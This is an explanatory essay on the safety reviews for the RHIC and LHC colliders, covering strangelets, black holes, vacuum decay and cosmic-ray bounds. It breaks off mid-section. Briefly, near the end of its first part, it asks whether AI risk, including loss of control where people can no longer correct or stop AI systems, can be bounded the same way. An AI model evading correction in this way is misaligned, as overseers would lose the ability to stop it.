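# Particle collider doomsday reviews as a precedent for dismissing speculative catastrophes, and whether AI risk can be bounded the same way

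## What did people fear the colliders might do?

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), on Long Island in the United States, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, are particle accelerators that smash tiny pieces of matter together at almost the speed of light. Before each machine started, some people feared that its collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. The laboratories asked physicists to examine the fear, they concluded that there was no danger, and both machines went ahead. Nobody had ever observed any of the feared processes, so these were speculative catastrophes, meaning disasters whose mechanism is hypothetical. The reviews are therefore a possible precedent for handling other speculative catastrophes, including those that some people expect from artificial intelligence (AI).

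### The two machines

Brookhaven National Laboratory began building RHIC in 1991. The machine reused the 3.8 km tunnel of a proton collider cancelled in 1983 (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). It was built mainly to collide the nuclei of gold atoms. A nucleus is a cluster of protons and neutrons, which are made of smaller particles called quarks, bound together by other particles called gluons. When two gold nuclei collide at RHIC's energies, their protons and neutrons melt, and for an instant the quarks and gluons move freely. This state of matter last filled the universe about a microsecond after the Big Bang.

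RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). WSHU (2026), a public radio station, reports more than 300 trillion collisions in total, including those of protons and lighter nuclei as well as gold. Engineers are now dismantling one of the two rings to make room for a machine that will collide electrons with nuclei.

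The LHC belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and has a circumference of 27 km. It mostly collides protons, but sometimes lead nuclei. Beams first circulated in September 2008, and collisions began in 2009. The last collisions for physics took place on 14 June 2026, and CERN switched the machine off two weeks later for an upgrade. It should be running again in 2030. Before the shutdown, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*, it had delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of two experiments and about 300 billion collisions of heavy nuclei to all its experiments combined.

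The energy of a single collision is tiny by everyday standards, though the figures can sound alarming. The LHC's design energy is 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV, or trillions of electronvolts) per proton. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of one proton collision to that of two mosquitoes flying into each other. Two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC have a combined energy of about 39 TeV, or some six millionths of a joule, while a pitched baseball carries more than a hundred joules.

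In 1999, a panel of physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they traced some of the public anxiety to a confusion between total energy and energy density. If total energy were what mattered, they wrote, hitting a major league fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. The ball's energy is spread over an immense number of atoms, none of which gets enough to do anything unusual. In a collider, the energy is concentrated in a region about as wide as a nucleus, and only this concentration could conceivably trigger new physics.

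The panel thought an even better measure was the energy at which individual quarks and gluons collide. The Tevatron near Chicago and LEP at CERN had already exceeded RHIC on that measure. RHIC was new in that it collided hundreds of quarks at once, in a larger volume. The LHC did reach new energies for individual quarks and gluons. This difference explains why the fears about the two machines were not quite the same.

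### Three feared mechanisms

Some people feared that a collision might pack matter tightly enough to make a microscopic black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that nothing that falls in can get out by ordinary means. They feared it would then settle inside the Earth and absorb it atom by atom. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider could make a black hole, because the gravitational pull between two fundamental particles is far too weak. But some theories give space extra dimensions that show up only at very short distances, and in some of these theories gravity could become strong at the energies of the LHC.

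A black hole made at the LHC would also have to last long enough to do harm. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose energy by radiating particles, and a microscopic one should vanish almost as soon as it forms. Physicists broadly agree that this radiation is real, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly. A disaster at the LHC therefore required suitable extra dimensions to exist, Hawking's prediction to be wrong, and the black hole to grow fast enough to matter within the Earth's lifetime.

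**Vacuum decay.** Physicists regard empty space, the vacuum, as a medium with a structure that may have several possible states. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, it is metastable, like a ball that will stay in a hollow partway down a hillside unless something knocks it out. A violent enough collision might push a tiny region of space into a lower-energy state. That region would then expand at the speed of light, past the Earth and beyond, converting everything it reached. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that the change would release enormous amounts of energy and alter the properties of the particles that make up all known matter.

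Physicists take seriously the idea that the vacuum might be metastable. According to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), the case for it calls for caution because it depends on extending the standard theory of particles to energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. Even if the vacuum is metastable, a collider would be dangerous in this way only if it could trigger the vacuum's decay.

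One fear was that a collider might produce a strangelet, a small lump of matter containing roughly equal numbers of three kinds of quark, called up, down and strange. Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. The strange quark is heavier, and particles that contain it normally decay within about a billionth of a second, but in the 1980s theorists considered whether this "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If it were, a strangelet that touched a nucleus might absorb it, turn its quarks into strange matter, and go on to the next nucleus, until the whole planet had changed.

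Jaffe and colleagues broke this story into four conditions, all of which would have to hold:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk, without the crushing pressure found inside a neutron star.
- Very small lumps must also last for a while, because a collision could make only small ones.
- A heavy-ion collision must be able to produce such a lump.
- The lump must settle into a form with negative electric charge.

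The last condition, negative charge, matters because a strangelet would have to attract positively charged nuclei to grow, and a positive strangelet would repel them. The panel considered each condition unlikely. It gave strangelets more attention than the other two mechanisms because forming one requires many quarks in one place, which RHIC provided.

### From the first papers to the first collisions

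Such worries are older than either machine. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a scare at the Bevalac, an accelerator in Berkeley, California. In 1974 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter might exist, and at a conference that year someone asked what would happen if it could grow. A committee of seven, including Lee, met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the Bevalac would not produce such matter.

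The committee gave two reasons. First, to be dangerous, the matter would have to be more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, which seemed very unlikely. Second, cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been striking the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without harming it. This was an early version of the cosmic-ray argument, which holds that collider collisions are safe because nature has made similar ones in vast numbers without disaster. The committee's report filled one page and few physicists ever saw it. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one.

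In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the same reasoning to vacuum decay in a short *Nature* paper, *How stable is our vacuum?* They calculated that, within the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, cosmic rays had collided with one another many times at energies far above those of any accelerator. Since the vacuum had survived those collisions, they saw no need to worry about laboratory ones. Hut extended the analysis to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven that September, shortly after the cancellation that left the tunnel free for RHIC.

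The public took little interest until March 1999, when *Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC under the headline "A Little Big Bang" that alarmed some readers. The July issue printed two of their letters. One was from Walter Wagner, who had calculated that RHIC could not make a small black hole but asked whether the calculation might be wrong. Frank Wilczek, soon to join the 1999 panel, replied that the black-hole scenario was "incredible". But he called strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", while adding that a doomsday from them was not plausible either. Kapusta doubts that this wording did much to comfort worried readers, understandably, because the reply, though careful physics, introduced a second possible catastrophe while dismissing the first. On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London published "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

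Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, convened the panel that same month. The laboratory posted the panel's report on 6 October, two days after RHIC's commissioning ceremony (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC*, 1999). The panel found no credible mechanism for a catastrophe and no reason to delay. RHIC's first gold collisions took place the next summer.

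People then began to fear the LHC at CERN. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, dates this to 2002, when the theorist Steven Giddings pointed out that extra dimensions might let the LHC make black holes, which the panel had ruled out for RHIC. CERN's director-general set up a safety group, and Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, accepted that black holes might appear but expected them to evaporate before doing any damage. Some physicists later questioned whether they would evaporate, so CERN appointed a second group in 2007. Its 2008 report, by Ellis and colleagues, also found no danger, drawing partly on a new analysis of what black holes would do to very dense stars.

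Not everyone was reassured. In the weeks before the LHC started, people telephoned CERN in tears and begged the staff not to switch it on. Opponents went to court in several countries, without success.

### A bound is not an estimate

Much of the later dispute was about what a number such as "one in five million" means. A risk bound is a ceiling on a probability, whereas a risk estimate is a best guess at the probability itself.

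Suppose a woman has crossed the same footbridge a thousand times and it has never given way. If the chance of collapse at each crossing were three in a thousand, the odds of a thousand safe crossings would be only about one in twenty. She can therefore say with some confidence that the chance is below three in a thousand. That is a risk bound, and she can reach it without knowing any engineering. It would be odd to offer the same figure as a risk estimate, since an engineer who had inspected the steel might put the chance at one in a billion. Another thousand safe crossings would halve the woman's bound without making the bridge any stronger.

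Her bound also depends on tomorrow's crossing being like the earlier ones. If she has always walked and now wants to drive a lorry across, a thousand safe walks are little evidence that the bridge will hold. It might hold a walker but not a lorry, and this possibility is a loophole, an assumption that would make the bound fail if true.

The cosmic-ray argument works the same way, with natural collisions in place of crossings. It is a bounding argument, which sets an upper limit on a risk without establishing what the risk is. The one-in-five-million figure came from a paper on strangelets by three physicists at CERN, and the judge and economist Richard Posner later made it famous as an annual probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth. Kapusta compares it with the odds in a lottery. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC might run forever without producing a strangelet, because strangelets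 may not exist. On this reading, the risk was at most one in five million and could well have been zero.

A bound on the risk can still be too high for comfort, and physicists disagree about how much weight to give one. The 1999 panel, Jaffe and colleagues, calculated several bounds but rested its case mainly on theory. It also warned that a determined critic can always invent a loophole: "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". The panel did not try to decide how low a bound ought to be, or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

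Both colliders have run for many years without destroying the Earth, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. If RHIC had carried a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe over its working life, a risk almost anyone would call outrageous, it would still very probably have closed without incident in 2026. If the physicists were right to set the fears aside, it was because of the arguments they had before the machines started.

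In 2009 the lawyer Eric Johnson, whose work Cartlidge describes, proposed that courts could judge the collider case by a method that would also work for nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI. One might take the collider episode as a reason to expect that frightening hypotheses about new technology will come to nothing, or one might think physicists could dismiss these particular fears only because they had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions to draw on. On the second view, the precedent helps with AI only if comparable theories or evidence can bound its risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

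## How did the RHIC reviews put a ceiling on the risk?

The 1999 panel dismissed the fear of black holes with a calculation from established physics, and the fear of vacuum decay by counting natural collisions. Strangelets were harder to dismiss. The panel had theoretical reasons to think that RHIC could not make a dangerous one, and it also had evidence from the Moon and from exploding stars. But that evidence turned out to have gaps, and much of the later argument among physicists was about them.

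### Black holes

A lump of matter becomes a black hole when enough mass sits in a small enough space. Jaffe and colleagues measured how near a RHIC collision would come to this with the ratio

2GM/(Rc²)

in which M is the mass, R is the size of the region that holds it, G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity, and c is the speed of light. When the ratio reaches 1, anything leaving the lump would need to travel at the speed of light, and the lump is a black hole. For the Earth the ratio is about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

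The panel chose values that would make the ratio as large as possible. It set M to the full energy of a collision, about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts (GeV, thousandths of a TeV), as if all of it ended up in one place. It set R to 10⁻¹⁵ cm, because a nucleus moving at nearly the speed of light flattens to about a hundredth of its ordinary thickness. It ignored the electric charge and the momentum of the quarks, both of which would resist a collapse. It reported a ratio of 10⁻²², but this is an arithmetical error, since the inputs give about 3 × 10⁻³³. The error overstates the danger, and the conclusion holds with either figure. A separate estimate of gravity's quantum effects came to about 10⁻³⁴, on a scale where 1 would make gravity as strong as the nuclear force.

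These figures measure how far a collision falls short of the conditions for a black hole. They are not probabilities, and neither luck nor repeated collisions would make up the shortfall. The argument is only as strong as the theory of gravity it relies on, which is why theories with extra dimensions later reopened the question for the LHC.

### Vacuum decay

The panel trusted theory less for vacuum decay. Theorists expected that triggering it would take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but the panel thought it difficult to give a compelling bound on those grounds alone, so it turned to Hut and Rees's 1983 count of cosmic-ray collisions.

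That count covers our past light cone, the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now, so a vacuum decay that began anywhere in it would already have arrived. Hut and Rees found that the region had survived some 100,000 collisions between single particles at energies of 10⁸ TeV or more. For heavy nuclei the panel used the separate count that Hut made afterwards, and wrote his result as

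N ≈ 10⁴⁷ × (f/f_iron)² × (56/A)²·⁷ × (100 GeV/E)³·⁴

N is the number of past collisions between two nuclei of the same kind. A is the number of protons and neutrons in each nucleus (56 for iron, 197 for gold), f is the fraction of cosmic rays that are such nuclei, and E is the energy per proton or neutron. For iron at RHIC's energy of 100 GeV, each bracketed term equals 1 and N is 10⁴⁷.

RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If each collision had a probability p of setting off a decay, the natural collisions would have set off about 10⁴⁷ × p decays. Since there has been none, p can hardly be much larger than 10⁻⁴⁷. Multiplying by the number of planned collisions gives a risk bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for the life of the machine.

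But RHIC collided gold, and gold is scarce in cosmic rays. The panel counted every nucleus with more than 70 protons and neutrons as "gold" and still had only about one for every 100,000 iron nuclei. Both nuclei in a collision have to be gold, so the number of natural collisions falls by a factor of 100,000 squared, from 10⁴⁷ to 10³⁷, and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The panel left out its own (56/A)²·⁷ factor here, and including it would weaken the bound about thirtyfold more. It also extrapolated the abundance of gold from measurements at lower energies. Neither point matters much, because the abundance would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a trillion before RHIC's gold collisions outnumbered nature's.

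This use of the cosmic-ray argument needs few assumptions. A bubble of new vacuum would expand from wherever it formed, so nobody has to know how fast the debris of a collision moves or what it hits next. (There is a complication, in that nobody would be here to do the sum if the answer had been different.)

Later work has supported the conclusion. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) reports that the standard theory of particles does seem to make the vacuum unstable, but that setting off its decay would take about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, each with enormous energy. Even the most violent collisions are extremely unlikely to produce that arrangement. Strumia also argues that natural collisions are probably tens of orders of magnitude more numerous than usually estimated, because the usual estimates count collisions in open space but leave out those where cosmic rays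 originate.

### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

In its theoretical case against strangelets, the panel considered the four conditions in turn, beginning with whether strange matter is stable in bulk. The existence of ordinary nuclei does not rule this out, because a nucleus could reach the strange state only by turning many of its quarks strange at once, which practically never happens. Turning only one or two of them strange raises its energy. But rough calculations suggest that the forces between quarks tend to push strange matter apart, and that it holds together only if theorists set a key parameter of their model below the values they normally favour. Searches had also found no strange matter. For example, a strangelet as heavy as a hundred protons might have a charge of only 7, so it would behave chemically like nitrogen but weigh seven times as much, and nobody has found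 such atoms. The panel judged stability "unlikely, but not impossible".

Surface tension should also make small strangelets less stable, just as it makes small nuclei less stable than iron. The panel did not expect strangelets with fewer than about 10 to 30 baryons (groups of three quarks, such as protons) to be stable. In crude models, some larger strangelets could survive for a while, but none could last long enough to leave the apparatus and come to rest.

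A collision would also have to make a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, and a heavy-ion collision is many times too hot for one to form. The panel compared the process to condensing something out of surroundings ten times hotter than itself. A strangelet also needs both strange quarks and baryons, but new strange quarks appear mostly in the middle of the collision, while baryons are densest in the fragments flying out at either end.

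To put a number on this, the panel used a model called coalescence, in which particles that leave a collision close together sometimes stick. Data from the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older accelerator at Brookhaven, supplied the figures. Each additional baryon multiplies the probability by 0.02, and each strange quark by roughly a further 0.2. Consider a dangerous strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1. It contains 60 quarks, and to have that charge it needs 19 up, 19 down and 22 strange ones. A pair of baryons sticks together in nearly every collision, so 18 more must join. The probability is

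0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned life.

The exponent is only a rough estimate, because it depends heavily on the model. For a harmless strangelet of the same size with a charge of +2, the panel's coalescence model gave one in 10⁴³ collisions, while a model that treats the collision as a hot gas in equilibrium gave one in 2 × 10²⁷. The two differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. Even the higher estimate implies a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶ that RHIC would ever make such a strangelet. The panel's rule was to trust such theory when it left a margin of many orders of magnitude, as it did here. Both models also predicted that strangelets would become rarer as the energy rose, so RHIC should be a worse place to make them than the AGS.

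One proposed mechanism, called strangeness distillation, did not fit this pattern. A hot drop of free quarks would cool by shedding particles from its surface. Strange antiquarks would leave more easily than strange quarks, so the drop would gradually become strange matter. The panel replied that such drops seemed to blow apart too quickly for slow evaporation, and that the ones at RHIC would contain too few baryons. Searches at the AGS had also found no strangelets, which limited their production there to less than about one per billion collisions. That limit alone would have been little reassurance, since RHIC planned 200 billion collisions.

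The last condition is a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, giving it a small positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also make the matter fly apart.

The conditions conflict with one another. Whatever makes strange matter more likely to be negatively charged makes it less likely to be stable, and a larger strangelet would last longer but be far harder to produce. This conflict is a better reason for confidence than four separate improbabilities would be, because a single mistaken assumption in the model is unlikely to mean that all four conditions are met.

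### What would happen to one that formed

If all four conditions held, the panel could see nothing that would save the Earth. A negative strangelet would fall into a nearby nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process with the next nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth at about 0.3 billionths of a gram. At five times that weight it would be larger than an atom and could keep growing whatever its charge. It would end up as a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

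Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, found an obstacle that the panel had missed. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so they are scarcer near a strangelet's surface, and this shortage adds positive charge. The added charge per baryon is about 0.3 divided by the cube root of the number of baryons. At a thousand baryons this is 0.03, whereas the negative charge of bulk strange matter is at most about 0.001 per baryon, even under assumptions that favour negative charge. A very small strangelet might still be negative, but as it grew it would turn positive and repel nuclei. It would need more than ten million baryons before its most stable charge could be negative again, and a gold collision supplies only about 400.

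Madsen's calculation is approximate, and least reliable where the forces between quarks are strongest, but the surface effect should appear in any model in which strangelets are stable. Wong, in *The Safety of Strangelets*, told readers of *Scientific American* that the result should remove any remaining doubts. But Madsen's paper is dated August 2000, so the panel could not have relied on it when it cleared RHIC the year before.

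The panel had also stated that positive strangelets posed no threat. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) pointed out that one might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun, where pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion. A strangelet would need human help to reach the Sun, but people do send spacecraft in that direction, and Kent thought reused detector parts were more likely than most objects to be aboard. He considered the danger small but worth handling carefully.

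### The evidence of the Moon

The panel did not want to depend on theory alone, so it also looked at evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays include fast iron nuclei, which reach the Moon's surface because there is no atmosphere to stop them. Iron makes up at least 1.2% of the atoms in lunar soil, based on the lowest reading from six Apollo landing sites. Iron has therefore been striking iron on the Moon for about five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

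The comparison with RHIC needs two corrections. At RHIC two nuclei met head-on, each with 100 GeV per proton or neutron. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs about 20,000 GeV per proton or neutron for an equally violent collision. Cosmic rays with that much energy are much rarer than less energetic ones.

A strangelet made on the Moon would also start out moving, and it would do no harm unless it came to rest in one piece. For the strangelet in the example above, the panel estimated the chance of surviving as

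exp[−350(γ − 1)]

where γ is a quantity from relativity that equals 1 at rest and increases with speed. About one in six would survive from a tenth of the speed of light. From half the speed of light, fewer than one in 10²³ would. The panel expected most strangelets to come from the fragments of the colliding nuclei. A few of those from the struck nucleus would then be almost at rest in the lunar soil. Many of RHIC's own strangelets would break up too, and after allowing for this the panel reduced the Moon's count by a factor of a million.

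How strong the resulting bound is depends on which natural collisions one accepts as similar to RHIC's:

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Bound on a disaster over RHIC's planned life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

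In the first row, a million-fold reduction turns 10²⁸ collisions into 10²², and dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The same steps in the last row, which covers the collisions most like RHIC's, give 1, which is no bound because every probability is at most 1. Jaffe and colleagues put most weight on the first row because they thought that strangelets were more likely at AGS energies than at RHIC's, and that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. These are reasonable judgements, but they come from the same theory that the lunar evidence was meant to back up.

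### The evidence of exploding stars

Dar and colleagues had pointed out a more basic loophole. Collisions might make strangelets only at rest in the centre of mass, the balance point of the two colliding nuclei. In a collider the nuclei meet with equal and opposite motion, so this point is stationary in the laboratory and a strangelet would drift slowly into the nearest wall. On the Moon the balance point moves forward at almost the speed of light, so every strangelet would break apart in the soil, and the Moon would survive however many had formed. Earlier experiments, which fired nuclei into fixed targets, would have been safe for the same reason.

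They therefore looked for a natural version of a collider and found it in the space between the stars, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Let p be the probability that one collision of gold or lead nuclei makes a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, cosmic rays would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
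2. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres and would collect the strangelets too, so the average star would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them.
3. A strangelet would consume its star and release about a hundred times as much energy as the light and motion of a supernova. With 25 billion stars in a typical galaxy and ten billion years for them to be contaminated, this would happen 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p times a year.
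4. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again. The rate in step 3 must therefore be below 2.5 per thousand years, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or one in fifty million. Dar and colleagues had made pessimistic choices throughout, counting only the heaviest nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. The panel calculated that also counting iron and lower energies would reduce the bound to about 10⁻²¹.

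A strangelet might instead consume its star too slowly to cause an explosion. The dying stars would then glow, and together they would outshine the rest of the galaxy unless p was about as small as before. On the most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes a hundred times as long to consume as the Earth, the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶ over ten years, or one in five million a year, which is Posner's figure.

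Dar and colleagues summarized the main result as showing that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that this misreads the bound. If p were exactly 10⁻¹⁹, a run of that length would be expected to produce one killer strangelet, so the bound allows a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed within the 500 million years. The bound supports only the claim that an early disaster is unlikely.

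### The loopholes and the panel's reply

The supernova bound also has a loophole. Strangelets made in space would have to survive for millions of years before a star formed around them, while those made at RHIC would need only about a ten-millionth of a second to reach solid matter and start growing. A strangelet with a lifetime between the two would decay harmlessly in space but be deadly on Earth. The panel answered that a ten-millionth of a second was already near the upper end of its estimates, and that a strangelet heavy enough to live that long would be much harder to make. It thanked Kent for correspondence on this point, along with Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the controversy.

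As devil's advocate, Kent added several more loopholes. If strangelets form only when gold strikes gold, the lunar bound fails without any special assumption about speed, because the Moon has too little gold. The supernova bound assumes that strangelets survive impacts at up to a tenth of the speed of light. It varies with the cube of that speed, so a limit of a hundredth of the speed of light would make it a thousand times weaker. Strangelets might also become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, the main gas in space, but not when they absorb heavier nuclei. Or the recoil from each absorption might speed them up until they broke apart.

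None of these defeats both bounds on its own. A short lifetime does not affect the lunar bound, because a strangelet made at rest in the Moon would have as much time to react as one made at RHIC. Production at rest does not affect the supernova bound, which Dar and colleagues designed for that case. A dangerous strangelet would need a separate property to escape each bound, in addition to meeting the four conditions. The panel called production only at rest "bizarre" and the short lifetime "less unphysical, but still highly contrived".

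The panel nevertheless changed its claims. The original report, which Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) dates to 28 September 1999, stated that the empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a strangelet disaster. According to Kent, it also described bounds as weak as one in ten thousand as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, the panel removed that language. In the revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. In April 2003, Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

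The panel treated the loopholes as a lesson in the pitfalls of worst-case analysis, and replied that compelling theoretical arguments still showed RHIC to be safe. A loophole removes a piece of evidence against dangerous strangelets without giving any reason to believe they exist, and Kent agreed that his objections did not affect the theoretical arguments. The case for RHIC's safety therefore rested on theory, which the panel did not try to convert into an overall probability. One cannot simply multiply the theoretical improbability by the cosmic-ray bound either, because, as Kent noted, the two are not independent. A mistake about how strangelets behave could undermine both.

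The supernova bound also weakens quickly as collider energy rises, because the most energetic cosmic rays are rare. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found a margin of safety about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's, and they advised physicists to look for a better argument.

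## Why did the LHC need a different argument?

The 1999 panel's calculation for black holes assumed that gravity follows the same law at very short distances as at long ones. Jaffe and colleagues had written that physicists should reconsider black holes whenever a machine opened up a new range of energies. The LHC was such a machine, and by then some theorists doubted that assumption about gravity.

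### How extra dimensions could strengthen gravity

Gravity weakens with the square of distance because it spreads out through three dimensions of space. Suppose that space has n more dimensions, each curled up to a size R. Objects much farther apart than R would feel ordinary gravity. At distances shorter than R, gravity would spread in 3 + n directions and its strength would vary as

1/r²⁺ⁿ

so it would rise much faster as two objects approached each other.

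In the ordinary theory, gravity between two particles rivals the other forces only at the Planck energy, which is more than 10¹⁵ TeV. Extra dimensions would lower this threshold to a new value M, where roughly

(Planck energy)² ≈ M²⁺ⁿ × Rⁿ

in units that express lengths as inverse energies. If M is 1 TeV, well within the LHC's reach, then R is about half a millimetre for two extra dimensions, 3.6 millionths of a millimetre for three, and less than the width of an atom for four or more, according to Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*. A single extra dimension works only if it is strongly curved.

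In such a world, two quarks that met at high enough energy could form a black hole about 10⁻¹⁹ metres across, thousands of times smaller than a proton. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) cites a prediction that the LHC might make up to one black hole every second.

CERN's 2003 review had relied on such black holes evaporating. By 2008 this looked less secure, because William Unruh, a leading theorist of Hawking radiation, had published doubts about how well physicists had established it. Johnson suggests in *The Black Hole Case* that this is why the second CERN group relied on cosmic rays instead.

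### The cosmic-ray count

When two LHC protons of 7 TeV meet head-on, the collision is as violent as one between a cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts and a proton at rest. Ellis and colleagues counted such cosmic rays by multiplying three numbers:

- About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second.
- The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres.
- The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

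The product is over 3 × 10²². The LHC's planners expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in all, so natural collisions on the Earth had already matched the whole programme about a hundred thousand times over. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so the figure for the Sun is about a billion.

This count treats the cosmic rays as protons. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so fewer iron nuclei have enough energy per particle. If every cosmic ray were iron, Giddings and Mangano's version of the estimate would fall to about 2 × 10²⁰ collisions, still around a thousand times the LHC's planned total.

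For vacuum decay, the count of cosmic-ray collisions is enough, as it was for RHIC. It also covers magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole that, in some theories, make protons fall apart. By the 2003 review's calculation, a monopole would destroy only a microgram of matter on its way out of the Earth. Monopoles would also interact so strongly with ordinary matter that the Earth would have stopped any made by cosmic rays, evidently without harm.

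### Fast black holes and slow ones

Black holes are harder to dismiss because the loophole that Dar and colleagues had found for strangelets also applies to them. Black holes made by cosmic rays would fly on at high speed, but some of those made in a collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold, so the Earth's survival is no evidence that the slow ones are harmless. *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker, 2008) calculated that a cosmic ray that made a black hole with a mass of 1 TeV would give it at least 500 TeV of kinetic energy. If it had no electric charge, it would cross the Earth in a fraction of a second and meet about one particle on the way. Giddings and Mangano estimated that slowing it down would take some three million kilometres of rock of the Earth's average density.

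Even at the LHC, most black holes would escape the Earth. The quarks inside a proton share its momentum unevenly, so the momenta of two colliding quarks rarely cancel exactly, and the resulting black hole would usually move far faster than the 11 km per second needed to escape. Giddings and Mangano put the chance of capture at no more than about one in 700 for a black hole of 4 TeV, and at less than one in 10,000 for one of 10 TeV. But if the LHC made millions of the lighter ones, the Earth would capture some of them.

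### Setting evaporation aside

Giddings and Mangano first argued that black holes this small would vanish almost at once. They conceded that Hawking's original derivation used physics at energies where nobody knows the laws, but other derivations avoid those energies and reach the same result. More generally, in quantum mechanics an object decays unless some conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary particles could carry away all the conserved quantities of a black hole formed from two quarks, so it should decay into them in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Koch and colleagues calculated that a 10 TeV black hole would lose mass at least 10³⁰ times faster than it could gain it.

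After making this case, Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that it was wrong, because they wanted a check that would hold even if black holes never evaporated.

They considered charged black holes first. Quarks carry electric charge, so a black hole made from two of them would often be charged too. It would then lose energy in matter as any other charged particle does, and physicists have measured that loss very accurately. The Earth would stop a black hole with one unit of charge and a mass up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun's limit is above 100 TeV. If such black holes could exist, cosmic rays would have left many of them in both bodies over billions of years, and both have survived.

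That leaves black holes that are stable and neutral. A black hole could lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles and one of each pair cancels some of the charge. But this process relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would shed its charge but never evaporate. They assumed it could happen anyway, and the rest of their paper deals with this case.

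*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on assessing very unlikely disasters, cites this layered structure as a good way to bound a risk. Each argument matters only if the ones before it have failed.

### Growth in the Earth and in dense stars

A trapped black hole grows at the rate

dM/dt = π × ρ × v × r²

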